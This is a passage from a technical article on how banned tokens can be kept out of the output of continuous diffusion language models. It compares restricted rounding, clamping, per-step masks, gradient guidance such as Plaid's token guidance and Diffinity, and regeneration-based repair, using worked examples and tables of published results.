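x(t−1) = a(t−1) · x̂0 + b(t−1) · ε

where x̂0 is the denoiser's clean-vector estimate and ε is fresh noise. Clamping changes one term:

x(t−1) = a(t−1) · Clamp(x̂0) + b(t−1) · ε

Each step then runs as follows:

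1. The denoiser estimates the clean vectors from x(t).
2. The program replaces each estimated vector with the nearest embedding in the table.
3. It adds noise at the next lower level and returns the result to the denoiser.

To enforce a ban, the program searches only the allowed set A in step 2. At position i it uses the embedding e_v of

v = the token in A for which ‖x̂0,i − e_v‖² is smallest

In this formula, x(t) affects the next step only through the estimate. Once "Angeles" has replaced "York", the vector at that position contains no trace of "York". "York" then affects the text only through the other words that the denoiser had already fitted to it.

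The two-city example shows how those words can change. As before, the model writes "New York" 60% of the time and "Los Angeles" 40% of the time. Suppose the four words have embeddings of length 1, all at right angles, and use CDCD's simpler noise rule, x = x0 + t · ε. By the odds formula given earlier, a vector placed on a word's embedding multiplies the odds of that word's city by e^(1/t²), or about 55 at a noise level of 0.5. Now suppose the denoiser is almost certain of New York when the ban begins:

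1. The restricted clamp turns the estimate into "New Angeles", and the program adds noise at level 0.5.
2. "New" multiplies the odds of New York by 55 and "Angeles" divides them by 55. The odds return to 1.5 to 1, so the added noise decides the matter. In 46% of runs it pushes "New" below 50%, and the clamp picks "Los".
3. In those runs both words now agree. At the next noise level, 0.4, the odds against New York are about 180,000 to 1 before noise. In the other runs the text is still "New Angeles", and fresh noise gives "Los" another chance.

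The text is "Los Angeles" in 46%, 71% and 85% of runs after clamped steps at noise levels of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, respectively. Restricted rounding alone would have produced "New Angeles" almost every time.

This calculation assumes an ideal denoiser. A real one was trained on few texts like "New Angeles", so its estimate for such an input may be poor.

### Averaging only the allowed embeddings

CDCD and Plaid allow a gentler per-step ban because their denoisers output a probability for every token at every step. In this masked form of score interpolation, the program sets the banned tokens' probabilities to zero, rescales the rest to add up to 1, and averages the allowed tokens' embeddings using those probabilities as weights.

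The corrected estimate follows from the ordinary one. At any position, the average splits into an allowed and a banned part:

x̂0 = Σ p_v · e_v (over allowed v) + Σ p_b · e_b (over banned b)

Let P be the total probability of the banned tokens. Subtracting the banned part and dividing by the remaining probability gives

masked x̂0 = (x̂0 − Σ p_b · e_b) / (1 − P)

In the earlier example with tea at (1, 0) and coffee at (0.6, 0.8), probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 gave an average of (0.88, 0.24). If the developer bans "tea", the formula gives (0.18, 0.24) / 0.3 = (0.6, 0.8), which is exactly "coffee". Masking the logits before the softmax is safer in practice, because when P is close to 1, the formula subtracts two nearly equal vectors and magnifies small numerical errors.

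With a single banned token b of probability p, the mask moves the estimate by

p / (1 − p) · (x̂0 − e_b)

which points directly away from the banned embedding. A token with a probability of 0.1% shifts the estimate by only a thousandth of its distance from that embedding. The shift is rarely exactly zero, however. Restricted rounding leaves a text without banned words unchanged, but a mask at every step can alter it slightly.

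The same mask would work in several newer models. *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* (Peng, Zheng and Zhang, 2026) presents PlaidQ, a 0.7-billion-parameter model that averages embeddings as Plaid does. Because its vocabulary has 152,000 tokens, the program computes the average in pieces instead of storing every probability. To apply the mask, it would only have to skip the banned tokens in two running sums, one of weighted embeddings and one of weights. ELF is harder to mask because it predicts vectors directly and computes token probabilities only at the end.

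The program must still restrict the final rounding, whichever model it uses, because an average of allowed embeddings can be closest to a banned one, as in the 40° example.

### Each position still changes separately

Within a single step, the mask, like restricted rounding, affects only the banned word's position. If "York" is banned and the denoiser gives "New York" 97%, the masked estimate is "Angeles" at the second position but still 97% "New" at the first. The first word can change in response only at the next step, when the denoiser receives the altered vector. Gradient methods can change both positions in the same step.

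Whether it reacts depends on how far the model has already settled. The table follows the first word through two large CDCD steps, each halving the noise and moving every vector halfway to its masked estimate. In the left column, the vectors initially favour neither city. In the right column, the second vector leans towards "York" and adds 3 to the exponent in the odds formula, as in the earlier example.

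| Noise level | "New", undecided start | "New", start leaning to "York" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 99.8% |
| 0.25 | under 0.001% | over 99.99% |

The mask produces "Los Angeles" from the undecided start but "New Angeles" from the other start, even though it acts at every step. CDCD adds no noise and moves each vector only part of the way at each step, so the second vector stays partly biased towards "York" as it moves towards "Angeles". This remaining bias keeps favouring "New" as the first word until that word is fixed. Diffusion-LM's clamp would have removed the bias immediately.

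### The disagreement over clamping

Even without a ban, researchers disagree about whether clamping is a good idea. Li and colleagues introduced it to make the vectors more precise and found that it reduced rounding errors. They add in a footnote that clamping at every step does little harm. Dieleman and colleagues tested it in CDCD and decided against it:

| CDCD version | Negative log-likelihood | Entropy |
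|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.392 | 7.237 |
| With clamping | 3.881 | 6.770 |
| No clamping, score temperature 0.9 | 3.838 | 7.028 |

Clamping made the text much more likely under the judge model, but also less varied. The last row shows that slightly lowering the score temperature improved likelihood more than clamping did and reduced entropy less than half as much.

*Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (Buzzard, 2025) measured both sides of this trade-off on a paraphrasing task. A model trained for three hours reworded Quora questions in five denoising steps. Clamping at each step raised the BLEU score against human paraphrases from 30.75 to 34.24. It also raised self-BLEU, which measures the overlap among five outputs for the same question, from 59.54 to 81.76. The paraphrases were better but much more alike, which Buzzard attributes to the model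 committing to one sequence earlier.

These results are compatible. Clamping replaces a blend of, say, 60% "New" and 40% "Los" with pure "New", so less likely words drop out early. That does little damage when one good paraphrase is enough, or when the measure is fluency, as it largely was for Diffusion-LM, but it matters more in open-ended writing.

Buzzard also proposes a remedy, stochastic clamping, which picks at random among nearby tokens and favours the nearest. At equal diversity, it gave better paraphrases than no clamping. A ban could sample the same way from only the allowed tokens. Another way to limit the harm would be to clamp only the positions whose nearest embedding is banned and leave the others as blends. No published work has tested either variant as a ban.

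### What truncation shows about a mask at every step

None of the studies discussed here banned chosen tokens at every denoising step of a continuous model and measured the resulting text. The closest published test is CDCD's truncation experiment, which uses the same arithmetic on different tokens. At each step, the program keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen share. It sets all the others to zero, rescales, and averages the remaining embeddings. Dieleman and colleagues obtained these results:

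| Share kept | Negative log-likelihood | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.392 | 7.237 |
| 90% | 4.303 | 7.188 |
| 80% | 4.217 | 7.137 |
| 50% | 3.955 | 6.965 |

The sampler evidently still works when some probabilities are set to zero at every step. The text becomes more predictable and less varied, as it does with clamping. Truncation at a share of 50% is closely related to clamping, because it keeps only one token whenever that token has more than half the probability. Dieleman and colleagues found that changing the score temperature or starting from weaker noise gave a better trade-off than truncation.

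Truncation always keeps the most probable token, though, and a ban matters most when it removes that token. The experiment is therefore evidence that the mask works mechanically, but it doesn't show how good a sentence is when the model has to build it around its second choice.

### When should the ban start?

A ban that starts late has to compete with all the words that already fit the banned one. Suppose a text contains k words tied to New York, such as "New" and "Manhattan", each with a counterpart in an equally long text about Los Angeles. The restricted clamp has replaced "York" with "Angeles". Under the assumptions of the clamping example, the chance that the next step switches the other words to Los Angeles is

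Φ( −[ (k − 1)/t + 0.405 · t ] / √(2k + 2) )

where 0.405 is the natural logarithm of the original odds, 1.5. This gives:

| Words tied to New York | Noise level 1 | Noise level 0.5 | Noise level 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 46% | 49% |
| 2 | 28% | 18% | 0.002% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.9% | practically 0% |

When "New" is the only word that has to change, it hardly matters when the ban starts, because only one context word counts against the substitute. Two context words already outweigh it, and once the noise level has fallen to 0.1, they almost never change to fit it. For a longer passage about New York, the ban would have to start earlier.

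Li and colleagues warn against clamping too early, because the model's word choices are not yet settled at high noise, and they suggest tuning the starting step. The starting step is easy to interpret in CDCD because the sampler spaces its steps so that each resolves about the same amount of uncertainty. A ban that starts at step 100 of 200 therefore begins with roughly half the uncertainty left.

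The best evidence on timing comes from an attempt to add words rather than ban them. In *GRAFT*, Yang and Pan (2026) found that ELF and another continuous model, LangFlow, write too few rare words, and they tried to force some in. Like a ban, this changes one word in the hope that the others will adapt.

Most of their attempts to intervene partway through failed. In one set of experiments on the smallest ELF model, they turned intermediate estimates into tokens, encoded those tokens as vectors and put them back into the run. Early in the run, this produced pieces of words that did not fit together. Late in the run, it changed little because the text had largely settled. Mixing the encoded tokens into every position at a weight of one quarter raised generative perplexity from 29 to 81. Fixing only 3% to 15% of positions was less harmful, but non-words (strings found in no dictionary) still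 became 2.2 to 4.5 times as common as usual.

Yang and Pan also tried pulling chosen positions gently towards a target word over several steps, but later steps undid the change. Stronger pulls kept the word but damaged the surrounding text. Only words supplied before the first denoising step persisted reliably.

GRAFT therefore runs the model partway, identifies rare words that are just behind the leading candidates, and restarts from the same noise with those words in place. After four such rounds, it generates the final text. On the smallest ELF model, this raised the share of rare words from 5.0% to 9.8% without adding non-words, and generation took 2.2 times as long. To adapt this method to a ban, a developer could run the model partway, choose an allowed substitute wherever a banned word is emerging, and restart with the substitute fixed.

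The failures may overstate the difficulty for a ban. ELF's vectors depend on the surrounding text, so a word encoded in the middle of a run may fit badly, a problem that Diffusion-LM's fixed embeddings would not have. The gentle pulls also stopped partway. A ban can continue to the end, which prevents later steps from restoring the forbidden word, though they can still restore the sentence that was built around it.

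One part of GRAFT is itself a small ban at the last step. A forced word can fuse with a leftover piece of the word that it displaced, so the program excludes pieces that continue a word from the position right after it. An extra rule fixes a word-starting token at that position from the first step, which lets the model plan for it:

| Smallest ELF model | Non-words | Forced words that survive intact |
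|---|---|---|
| No rule for the next position | 2.71% | 87.4% |
| Continuation pieces excluded at the end | 2.47% | 100% |
| Next position also fixed from the start | 1.78% | 100% |

The drop in the last row suggests that early notice helps, but Yang and Pan also changed the spacing of the denoising steps in that row. In a separate run without forced words, the new spacing alone lowered the non-word rate from 2.35% to 2.01%.

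How well the rest of a sentence adapts also depends on training. Yang and Pan trained two versions of a 44-million-parameter model and gave one of them some of the correct words in half of its training examples. When they then revealed 10% of the words in a text, that version filled in 24.1% of the hidden words correctly, and the other filled in 7.2%. Dieleman and colleagues similarly give CDCD a random selection of words in many training examples, so it may respond better to a fixed substitute than a model trained only to generate whole texts.

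The averaging mask largely avoids the problem of starting too early. Near pure noise, the denoiser gives most words a low probability, so the mask barely changes the estimate and doesn't force an early choice of word. Its effect grows as the banned word becomes more likely. It would be sensible to apply the mask from the first step and clamp only at later steps, though no published experiment compares the two schedules for a ban.

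### Self-conditioning gives the banned word another way in

Most continuous language models also pass information between steps through self-conditioning, which gives the denoiser its previous prediction as an extra input alongside the noisy vectors. The denoiser can then refine a rough guess instead of starting afresh. In *Continuous diffusion language models*, Dieleman writes that almost every such model uses self-conditioning because it improves the text so much, although researchers do not fully understand why. In CDCD, self-conditioning lowered negative log-likelihood from 4.781 to 4.392 with almost no change in entropy.

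CDCD feeds the probability-weighted average of the embeddings back to the denoiser at the next step. If the program masks only the estimate that moves the vectors, the denoiser still receives a vector close to "York" and keeps fitting the other words to "York". The program should therefore apply the mask first, then use the masked average both to move the vectors and as the feedback.

Leaving the extra input blank would also close this route, but it would make the generated text much worse. When Dieleman and colleagues trained CDCD with self-conditioning and then generated text without it, negative log-likelihood rose to 4.892, worse than for a model trained without self-conditioning.

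Changing the feedback can give the denoiser inputs unlike those it was trained on. A denoiser trained on blends may handle a sequence of exact embeddings badly, so Dieleman and colleagues treat clamping as a choice to make before training when a model uses self-conditioning. The averaging mask changes the feedback less than clamping does when the banned word is unlikely, but it can replace most of the fed-back vector when the word is nearly certain.

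In GRAFT, Yang and Pan hold a word in place in LangFlow by writing its embedding into the noisy vector, the clean-vector estimate and the fed-back prediction at every step. They also tried leaving the fed-back prediction alone. Without the rule that fixes the next position, this raised the share of rare words by 3.87 percentage points instead of 2.66, but when the rule was used, the gain fell from 5.33 points to 2.92. The case for masking the feedback is strong in principle, but the effect of doing so needs testing in each model.

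### Models that take only a few steps

An early ban helps only through the denoising steps that follow it, and recent models take fewer steps. The usual way to reduce the number of steps is distillation, in which a student model learns to do in a few steps what its teacher does in many. Peng and colleagues distilled PlaidQ into a 16-step student that solved 31.8% of HumanEval programming problems within ten attempts. The teacher, run with 128 to 512 steps, solved at most 28.6%.

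A one-step version solved 7.1% of the HumanEval problems on the first attempt, compared with 0.09% for PlaidQ in one step without distillation. Peng and colleagues point out that such a model has no later denoising step to correct an early decision. It does run the network once more to choose the tokens, so a mask on the single estimate could still affect the other words. But the vectors are almost free of noise by then, and at low noise a denoiser tends to predict each word from its own vector rather than from the neighbouring ones.

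Flow maps make the limit explicit. A flow map is a network that learns to jump directly between distant noise levels. Davis, Filippova and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Categorical Flow Maps*, trained one with 1.7 billion parameters that writes varied text in as few as four steps. Time runs from 0 for noise to 1 for text, and a jump from time s to time u is

x(u) = x(s) + (u − s)/(1 − s) · (π − x(s))

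where π holds a probability for every token at every position. A program can mask π just as it masks CDCD's probabilities. With four equal jumps, each vector moves a quarter, a third, a half and finally all of the way to π, so the other words have three chances to react after the first masked jump. With one jump, s is 0 and u is 1, and the formula reduces to x(1) = π. Masking π and taking the top token is then exactly restricted rounding, and "New Angeles" is as likely as before.

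Even with four jumps, the mask is cruder than it would be over 200 small steps. For a long jump, π sums up the whole path the model would have taken without the ban, so its probabilities for the first word already reflect many small adjustments towards "York". The mask removes "York" but leaves those adjustments in place.

If a developer knows the ban in advance, distillation could help. Peng and colleagues train their one-step student to reproduce the text that the teacher generates from the same initial noise. The developer could apply the ban at every step of the teacher's generation, or discard the teacher's texts that contain a banned word, so that the student would learn from sentences that avoid it. Each new list of banned words would require new training.

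## Can guidance steer the model away from a banned word?

A mask at every step changes the clean-vector estimate only at the banned word's position, so the other words can respond only at later steps. Guidance can move all the vectors in the same step. The program computes the probability that the current noisy vectors will turn into allowed text. It then pushes the vectors in the direction that would raise this probability fastest, which is the gradient of the probability's logarithm.

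Bayes' rule explains why this is the right push. If x stands for the noisy vectors, then

∇ log p(x | allowed) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log P(allowed | x)

The first term on the right is the score, which the sampler already follows, and the second is the guidance. According to *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026), this kind of guidance provably samples from the conditional distribution, unlike restricted rounding. However, the proof assumes the true value of P(allowed | x) at every noise level, and a program has only an estimate.

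In classifier guidance, the standard version, the estimate comes from a separate network that a developer trains to predict from noisy vectors whether the finished text will have some property. For a word ban, a denoiser that outputs token probabilities makes the extra network unnecessary. If pᵢ is the total probability of the banned tokens at position i, a natural estimate is

P(allowed | x) ≈ (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂) · … · (1 − pₙ)

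### Why the gradient reaches the other words

The denoiser computes each pᵢ from the vectors at all positions. A small change to the vector for "New" therefore changes the probability of "York" next to it, and the gradient includes that effect. Backpropagation, also used to train neural networks, computes the gradient for every vector in one backward pass through the denoiser.

The two-city example shows how large the push is. With CDCD's noise rule, adding the gradient to the score amounts to changing the clean-vector estimate to

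guided x̂0 = x̂0 + γ · t² · ∇ log P(allowed | x)

where γ is the guidance scale, equal to 1 in Bayes' rule. Let p be the probability of New York. Since "York" can appear only at the second position, P(allowed | x) is 1 − p. By the odds formula given earlier, the gradient at the first position is −p · (e_New − e_Los) / t². The ordinary estimate there is p · e_New + (1 − p) · e_Los, so with γ = 1 the guided estimate is

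p · e_New + (1 − p) · e_Los − p · (e_New − e_Los) = e_Los

The same calculation gives "Angeles" at the second position. Because p cancels out, the result is the same however strongly the vectors lean towards New York. For the start at which the denoiser gives New York 97%, the estimates are:

| Method | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | New 97%, Los 3% | York 97%, Angeles 3% |
| Mask | New 97%, Los 3% | Angeles 100% |
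| Guidance, γ = 1 | Los 100% | Angeles 100% |

From this start, the mask ended with "New Angeles" even though it acted at every step. Guidance ends with "Los Angeles".

Real denoisers fall short of this, partly because at low noise they tend to predict each word from its own vector, as Gao and colleagues found with Difformer. If the probability of "York" no longer depends on the first vector, the gradient with respect to that vector is zero, and guidance changes only the second word, just as a mask would. For Plaid, Gulrajani and Hashimoto (2023), in *Likelihood-Based Diffusion Language Models*, split a token's ideal logit into two terms, one for how well the token matches the vector at its own position and one for how well it fits the vectors everywhere else. The program calculates the first term directly, and the network learns the second. Only the second term lets a ban affect other words,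 so guidance should start while the noise is still high enough for context to matter.

The product formula is also inaccurate when banned words depend on one another. Suppose a story mentions Maria either five times or not at all, with a 50% chance of each. The true probability that the story omits "Maria" is 50%, but the formula gives 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The product's logarithm is five times the correct value, so the push is five times too strong.

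A guidance scale above 1 has a similar effect. At γ = 2.5, the estimate for the first word in the table would be −145% "New" and 245% "Los", which is well beyond the embedding of "Los". This overshoot shrinks as p falls, so guidance has little effect once the banned word is unlikely.

### Plaid's token guidance

Gulrajani and Hashimoto introduced this use of the denoiser's own probabilities as token guidance. Plaid is trained without prompts or conditions, but a user can still steer it by choosing which probability to raise. For a phrase at a given place, that probability is the product of the phrase's token probabilities at those positions. For a word anywhere in the text, it is the word's average probability over all positions. The user can also steer away from any condition y, such as the presence of a banned word, by raising 1 − p(y | x).

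The strength of the guidance depends heavily on how the program defines p(y | x) for a word anywhere in the text. Suppose the banned word has a probability of 90% at one position in a 100-token text and 0% at the others. Averaging over positions gives only 0.9%, so 1 − p is 99.1% and there is almost nothing to improve. Multiplying the values of 1 − p at each position gives 10%, and the push against the word at that one position is about 1,000 times as strong. The average suits a required word, which needs to appear only once, but a ban should use the product.

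Gulrajani and Hashimoto tried one ban, asking for texts that contained "Donald" but not "Trump". They print eight random samples with the ban and eight that only had to contain "Donald". "Trump" appears in four of the eight samples without the ban and in none of those with it. If the ban had made no difference, all four "Trump" texts would fall in the group without the ban only about 4% of the time. Sixteen short texts are still weak evidence, and the paper gives no success rate for a larger sample.

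The samples show sentences adapting to the ban. In one sample generated without it, Donald Trump's executive order bans immigration from seven countries. With the ban, in one sample the government hires "Donald V. Davis, a former senior aide", and others mention the football player Aaron Donald and a "Donald Sterling protester". A ban at rounding would have kept the executive order and changed only Trump's surname.

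The ban worked, but fewer texts met the other condition. Three of the eight texts with the ban contain "Hillary" instead of "Donald", while all eight without the ban contain "Donald". The two names occur in similar political news, so the push may have moved a vector to a related first name, though we can't confirm this from the samples.

### Diffinity extends guidance to whole patterns

Token guidance cannot express conditions such as "this word comes before that one", or handle a word that the model may split into tokens in several ways. Kim and colleagues removed this limit with Diffinity, which steers Plaid towards text that matches any given regular expression (a standard notation for text patterns). Diffinity turns the expression into a finite automaton aligned with Plaid's tokenizer, as described earlier for phrase bans.

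At each denoising step, the program uses a series of matrix multiplications to run the summing version of the earlier recurrence on the denoiser's token probabilities. The result is the probability that the text fits the pattern.

The program then adds the gradient to Plaid's ordinary step:

x(t−1) = μ(x(t), t) + γ · σ² · ∇ log P(pattern | x(t)) + σ · ε

Here μ is the mean that Plaid predicts for the next vectors, σ is the standard deviation of the noise at that step, and ε is fresh noise. For the earlier ban on the phrase "New York", with "New" at 90% and "York" at 80%, the gradient pushes down the probabilities of both words, slightly harder for "York". Because the denoiser depends on context, the effect then spreads to the rest of the text.

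Kim and colleagues describe the calculated probability as exact. It is exact if the program draws each token independently, which is how their decoder defines a text. As the Maria example shows, it is not the true probability that the text behind the noisy vectors fits the pattern. They back the claim that their method respects Plaid's preferences with a small experiment. The text had to begin either with "It" or with a second option, which they made longer and less likely each time. The table shows how often the second option won, beside the share implied by the probabilities of another language model, Llama 3.1 8B:

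| Alternative to "It" | Llama's estimate | Diffinity | GPT-2 Small with a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 91% | 85% | 55% |
| The first | 10% | 3% | 63% |
| The first rule of Fight Club is | 0.0001% | 0% | 56% |

With the autoregressive mask, the model samples "The" or "It" before the unlikely continuation can influence the choice, so the shares barely change. With Diffinity, the shares fall, as they should. Llama is a different model from Plaid, so the match need not be exact.

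### How well did Diffinity work?

The main test used 180 patterns and texts of 64 tokens. Seventy patterns were JSON schemas, which specify the fields of a data file. The other 110 were natural-language patterns, most of which required one or two common English words in a certain place or order. For example, a given word had to be the third in the text, or two words had to appear with exactly two others between them. The test used Llama 3.1 8B to measure perplexity and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate fluency out of 100.

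At a guidance scale of 2.5, Diffinity satisfied the constraints in 68.4% of JSON samples and 92.9% of natural-language samples. Plaid's own token guidance can express three of the six types of natural-language pattern if one ignores the different ways of splitting words. It reached 59.4% on these, while Diffinity's rates for the same three types average 95.0%.

| System | Natural-language patterns met | Perplexity | Fluency |
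|---|---|---|---|
| Plaid, no constraint | – | 61.6 | 46.0 |
| Plaid with Diffinity | 92.9% | 60.0 | 35.8 |
| LLaDA, no constraint | – | 23.9 | – |
| LLaDA with DINGO | 95.5% to 100% by type | 222.8 | 3.4 to 4.0 by type |
| GPT-2 Large with a mask | 20.5% | 68 to 402 by type | 37.2 |

Guidance did not harm Plaid's text as measured by perplexity, but the fluency rating fell by more than a fifth, a loss that Kim and colleagues call relatively low. Raising the guidance scale from 1 to 2.5 improved perplexity from 73.6 to 60.0 but lowered fluency from 39.4 to 35.8. The fluency rating is probably the better measure here, because perplexity rewards predictable text. In one category, the ten samples that missed the pattern repeated phrases, which gave them an excellent perplexity of 19.6 but a fluency of 1.0.

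A higher scale made the method more reliable, raising JSON satisfaction from 30.4% at a scale of 1 to 68.4% at 2.5. The best setting in practice therefore differs from the scale of 1 that follows from Bayes' rule.

Kim and colleagues also trained three ordinary classifiers on their patterns. The classifiers could tell matching from non-matching texts fairly well, but guidance with the best of them met only 2.3% of the natural-language patterns and none of the JSON schemas, even though guidance raised the classifier's average score from 0.4 to 0.6. A text that nearly fits a pattern still fails, so a score that can be high for near misses is a poor target. A word ban is just as strict, which favours calculating the probability directly.

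Diffinity took about two to three times as long as unconstrained generation. With the smallest automaton, one sample took 73.6 seconds instead of 33.3. The time grows with the number of transitions in the automaton, and bans need many because almost every token is allowed in every state. With Plaid's 32,000 tokens, a ban on the string "cat" needs roughly 100,000 transitions, about as many as the smallest automaton in the study. Twenty banned words of ten letters each could need over six million. Beyond three million, the matrices can take more memory than Plaid. Kim and colleagues expect better data structures to cut the overhead by a factor of ten to a hundred. A ban on single tokens needs no automaton, only the product formula.

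### Does hard filtering ruin the text?

The DINGO row seems to be strong evidence against filtering. LLaDA started with much better perplexity than Plaid but ended with much worse. DINGO had forced it to include words that its predictions did not favor, and the fluency ratings suggest that the results were barely readable.

The comparison has serious limits as evidence about bans. LLaDA is a masked model with eight billion parameters and Plaid is a continuous one with 1.3 billion, so the experiment changed the type of model and the method of control together. DINGO also picks the most probable text that fits the constraint, whereas Diffinity keeps adding random noise. Diffinity's developers ran the comparison, and nobody else has published a repeat of it.

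Most importantly, the patterns required words rather than forbidding them. Forcing a word in is usually harder than leaving one out, since any given word is absent from most texts. GPT-2's low success rate is even weaker evidence about bans, because the model often failed by extending an early word until it ran out of tokens for the required one. A token ban doesn't require anything to appear, so an autoregressive mask always satisfies it.

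Filtering worked much better when the prompt already steered the model toward output that the constraint allowed. Suresh and colleagues tested DINGO on maths word problems whose answers had to be valid expressions, with four worked examples in the prompt. The share of correct answers rose for all four models, for instance from 19% to 32% for the instruction-tuned LLaDA.

An experiment by Dang and Ermon helps to explain the difference. Masked models usually fix their most confident predictions first. Dang and Ermon filtered out invalid texts in both of the versions below, but in the second they also recalculated the confidence at every position to take account of the constraint. The figures are the percentages of correct function calls:

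| Model and format | No filter | Filter only | Filter and recalculated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream, JSON | 74.6 | 77.5 | 76.6 |
| LLaDA, JSON | 67.8 | 69.1 | 69.0 |
| Dream, Python | 56.1 | 68.4 | 76.4 |
| LLaDA, Python | 60.1 | 58.7 | 71.4 |

Recalculation made almost no difference in JSON, which both models handled well. In Python format, where they made many more mistakes, it added 8 to 13 points, and the filter alone slightly hurt LLaDA's results. Banning an unlikely word resembles the JSON case, because the filter has little to change. If the model was about to write the banned word, the other positions need to be adjusted too, and guidance adjusts them through the denoiser.

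### Constrained Discrete Diffusion

*Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (Cardei, Christopher and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for discrete models that achieved full compliance with much less damage than DINGO did in Kim and colleagues' test. At every denoising step, the method corrects the token probabilities. It searches for the probabilities closest to the model's own, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, for which the most probable tokens form an acceptable text. When a classifier determines acceptability, the method follows the classifier's gradient, with a penalty that increases until the text passes.

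They report no violations in any experiment. In one experiment, a masked model with 110 million parameters, MDLM, continued 1,000 toxic prompts, and a classifier scored the toxicity of the continuations. At the strictest threshold, violations fell from 32.1% to zero. A judge model's coherence rating stayed at about 20 out of 100, but mean perplexity rose from 46.7 to 61.6. In another test, a larger model had to put a given word at a given position. Violations fell from 97.5% to zero and coherence rose from 34.8 to 65.1, but perplexity also rose, from 21.9 to 26.6.

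These results are good evidence that strict control at every step need not ruin a text. Perplexity rose, so "fluency preserved" is slightly too generous, although coherence held steady or improved. The word-position test also favoured the method, because the prompt named the required word and the developers had tuned the model on similar instructions.

None of the experiments banned a word. *Constrained Discrete Diffusion for Language, Chemistry, and Code*, the research group's project page, gives "do not include the word 'kill'" as a possible rule. For such a rule, the correction would change probabilities only at the banned word's position, and only enough to stop the word from ranking first. If "York" is banned and has 97% to 3% for "Angeles", the closest probabilities that meet the rule are 50% each. The first word's probabilities stay the same until the denoiser runs again, so for a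 single banned token the method behaves more like a mask than like guidance.

Zero violations is also only an experimental result, whereas restricted rounding guarantees it. Suresh and colleagues note that the method's search is not guaranteed to find an acceptable text, and it can be slow. At the strictest toxicity threshold, the median time per sample roughly doubled, but a few difficult samples made the average 87 times as long. *Primal-Dual Guided Decoding for Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2026) reports an overhead of 5 to 20 times, while the project page describes the overhead as negligible.

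### Guidance followed by restricted rounding

A program can apply guidance during denoising and then exclude the banned word from the candidates at the rounding step. Guidance can change the whole sentence, but it sometimes leaves the banned word in, so the restriction is needed to guarantee its removal. Restricted rounding alone always removes the word but doesn't adjust the rest of the sentence. Applying guidance first leaves fewer words to replace during rounding.

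Guidance could reduce the number of samples that restricted rounding alters, because it alters only those that would otherwise contain a banned token. If guidance cut the share of such samples from half to 7%, roughly Diffinity's failure rate on natural-language patterns, restricted rounding would alter only 7% of samples. Guidance changes the other samples too, but it does so while the denoiser can still make the words fit together.

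No published study appears to have tested this combination in a continuous diffusion model. Kim and colleagues finish with ordinary rounding over the full vocabulary. Masking banned tokens at that step would take very little code, and the useful measurement would be how coherent the remaining altered sentences are.

Those sentences are likely to be the hard cases. In the JSON test, six of the 70 schemas failed in all ten attempts. If every schema had the average 68.4% chance of success, a given schema would fail ten times in a row only about once in 100,000 cases. Failures under a ban may likewise be concentrated on certain prompts, such as questions to which the banned word is the natural answer. Restricted rounding would still have to make a late replacement for these prompts, with the problems described earlier.

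A program that combines guidance with a mask at every step must calculate the guidance from the denoiser's original probabilities, before applying the mask. Once the mask has set the banned tokens' probabilities to zero, P(allowed | x) is 1 whatever the vectors are, so its gradient is zero and guidance has no effect.

If the banned word is uncommon, generating without guidance and discarding samples that contain the word is often faster than guidance. With the times measured for Plaid and an assumed 93% success rate, guidance takes about 79 seconds per acceptable text. Rejection takes 33.3 seconds divided by the share of samples that pass, so it is faster when more than about 42% pass. Rejection also samples exactly from the conditional distribution. Guidance saves time when the banned word would appear in most samples, which is also when restricted rounding alone would do the most damage.

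## Can the sentence be repaired after the banned word is replaced?

If a ban produces "New Angeles", the program can try to repair the text. It can regenerate the surrounding words to fit the substitute, use a decoder that takes context into account, or generate several texts under the ban and pick the best. Researchers have tested all three techniques for other purposes, but using them with a ban is a proposal.

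### Regenerating the words around the substitute

The procedure would run as follows:

1. The program applies restricted rounding and notes each position where the ban changed the choice.
2. It keeps the substitutes and adds noise to the vectors at all other positions.
3. It denoises again, holding the substitutes in place and masking the banned tokens.
4. It applies restricted rounding again.

In the two-city example, the program keeps "Angeles" and blurs "New". Since only "Los" precedes "Angeles", an ideal denoiser changes the first word to "Los". Step 4 preserves the output guarantee. Without that step, "York" could reappear at a regenerated position.

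Repair can make each text coherent but still produce some texts too often. In the earlier example of a ban on "coffee", restricted rounding produced "drank tea" and "drank water" 30% of the time each and "ground tea" 40%. Keeping "tea" and regenerating the first word changes "ground tea" to "drank tea", which the model does write, but "drank tea" then makes up 70% of the output, compared with 50% in the conditional distribution. Regenerating the second word too, with "drank" fixed and "coffee" still banned, restores the even split. This alternation is a form of Gibbs sampling, a standard method that usually needs many rounds. It approaches the right distribution if the model's probabilities are accurate and the rounds can reach every allowed text.

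If step 2 adds too little noise, every word stays recognisable and the denoiser copies it. For CDCD, a rough calculation with 32,000 embeddings at right angles to each other suggests that words stop being recognisable between noise levels 2 and 3. At level 2, a wrong token is almost never nearer to the vector than the right one, while at level 3 two or three wrong tokens are nearer on average. The neighbouring words raise this threshold, because words that suit New York also help the denoiser recover "New". With far more noise, the program loses the original text and writes a new one around a single fixed word.

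The program also needs to hold the substitute in place. It could write the substitute's embedding back into the sequence at every step, with that step's level of noise. This works even for a model trained only to generate whole texts. Dieleman and colleagues write that it is less effective than training a model to accept fixed words, though they give no figures for text. A likely reason is that noise hides the fixed word early on. With embeddings of length 1, a noisy "Angeles" at noise level 2 typically lowers the odds of New York by a factor of only about 1.3.

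CDCD therefore receives fixed words as a separate, noise-free input, along with a marker of their positions. In training, half of the examples fix a random selection of words and half fix the beginning of the text. Training on this mixture did not make the model worse at continuing a text. It gave a negative log-likelihood of 4.392, compared with 4.417 for training only on beginnings of random length.

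Repairing a text by regeneration takes at most one extra run of the model. If a share G of samples contains no banned token, repairing the others takes at most 2 − G runs per text on average, while discarding them and sampling again takes 1/G. When G is 90%, repair takes up to 1.10 runs and resampling takes 1.11. When G is 10%, repair takes up to 1.9 and resampling takes 10. Resampling follows the model's distribution conditioned on there being no banned token. Repair is less accurate, so it is useful mainly when the banned word is common.

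### Can the denoiser find the damage itself?

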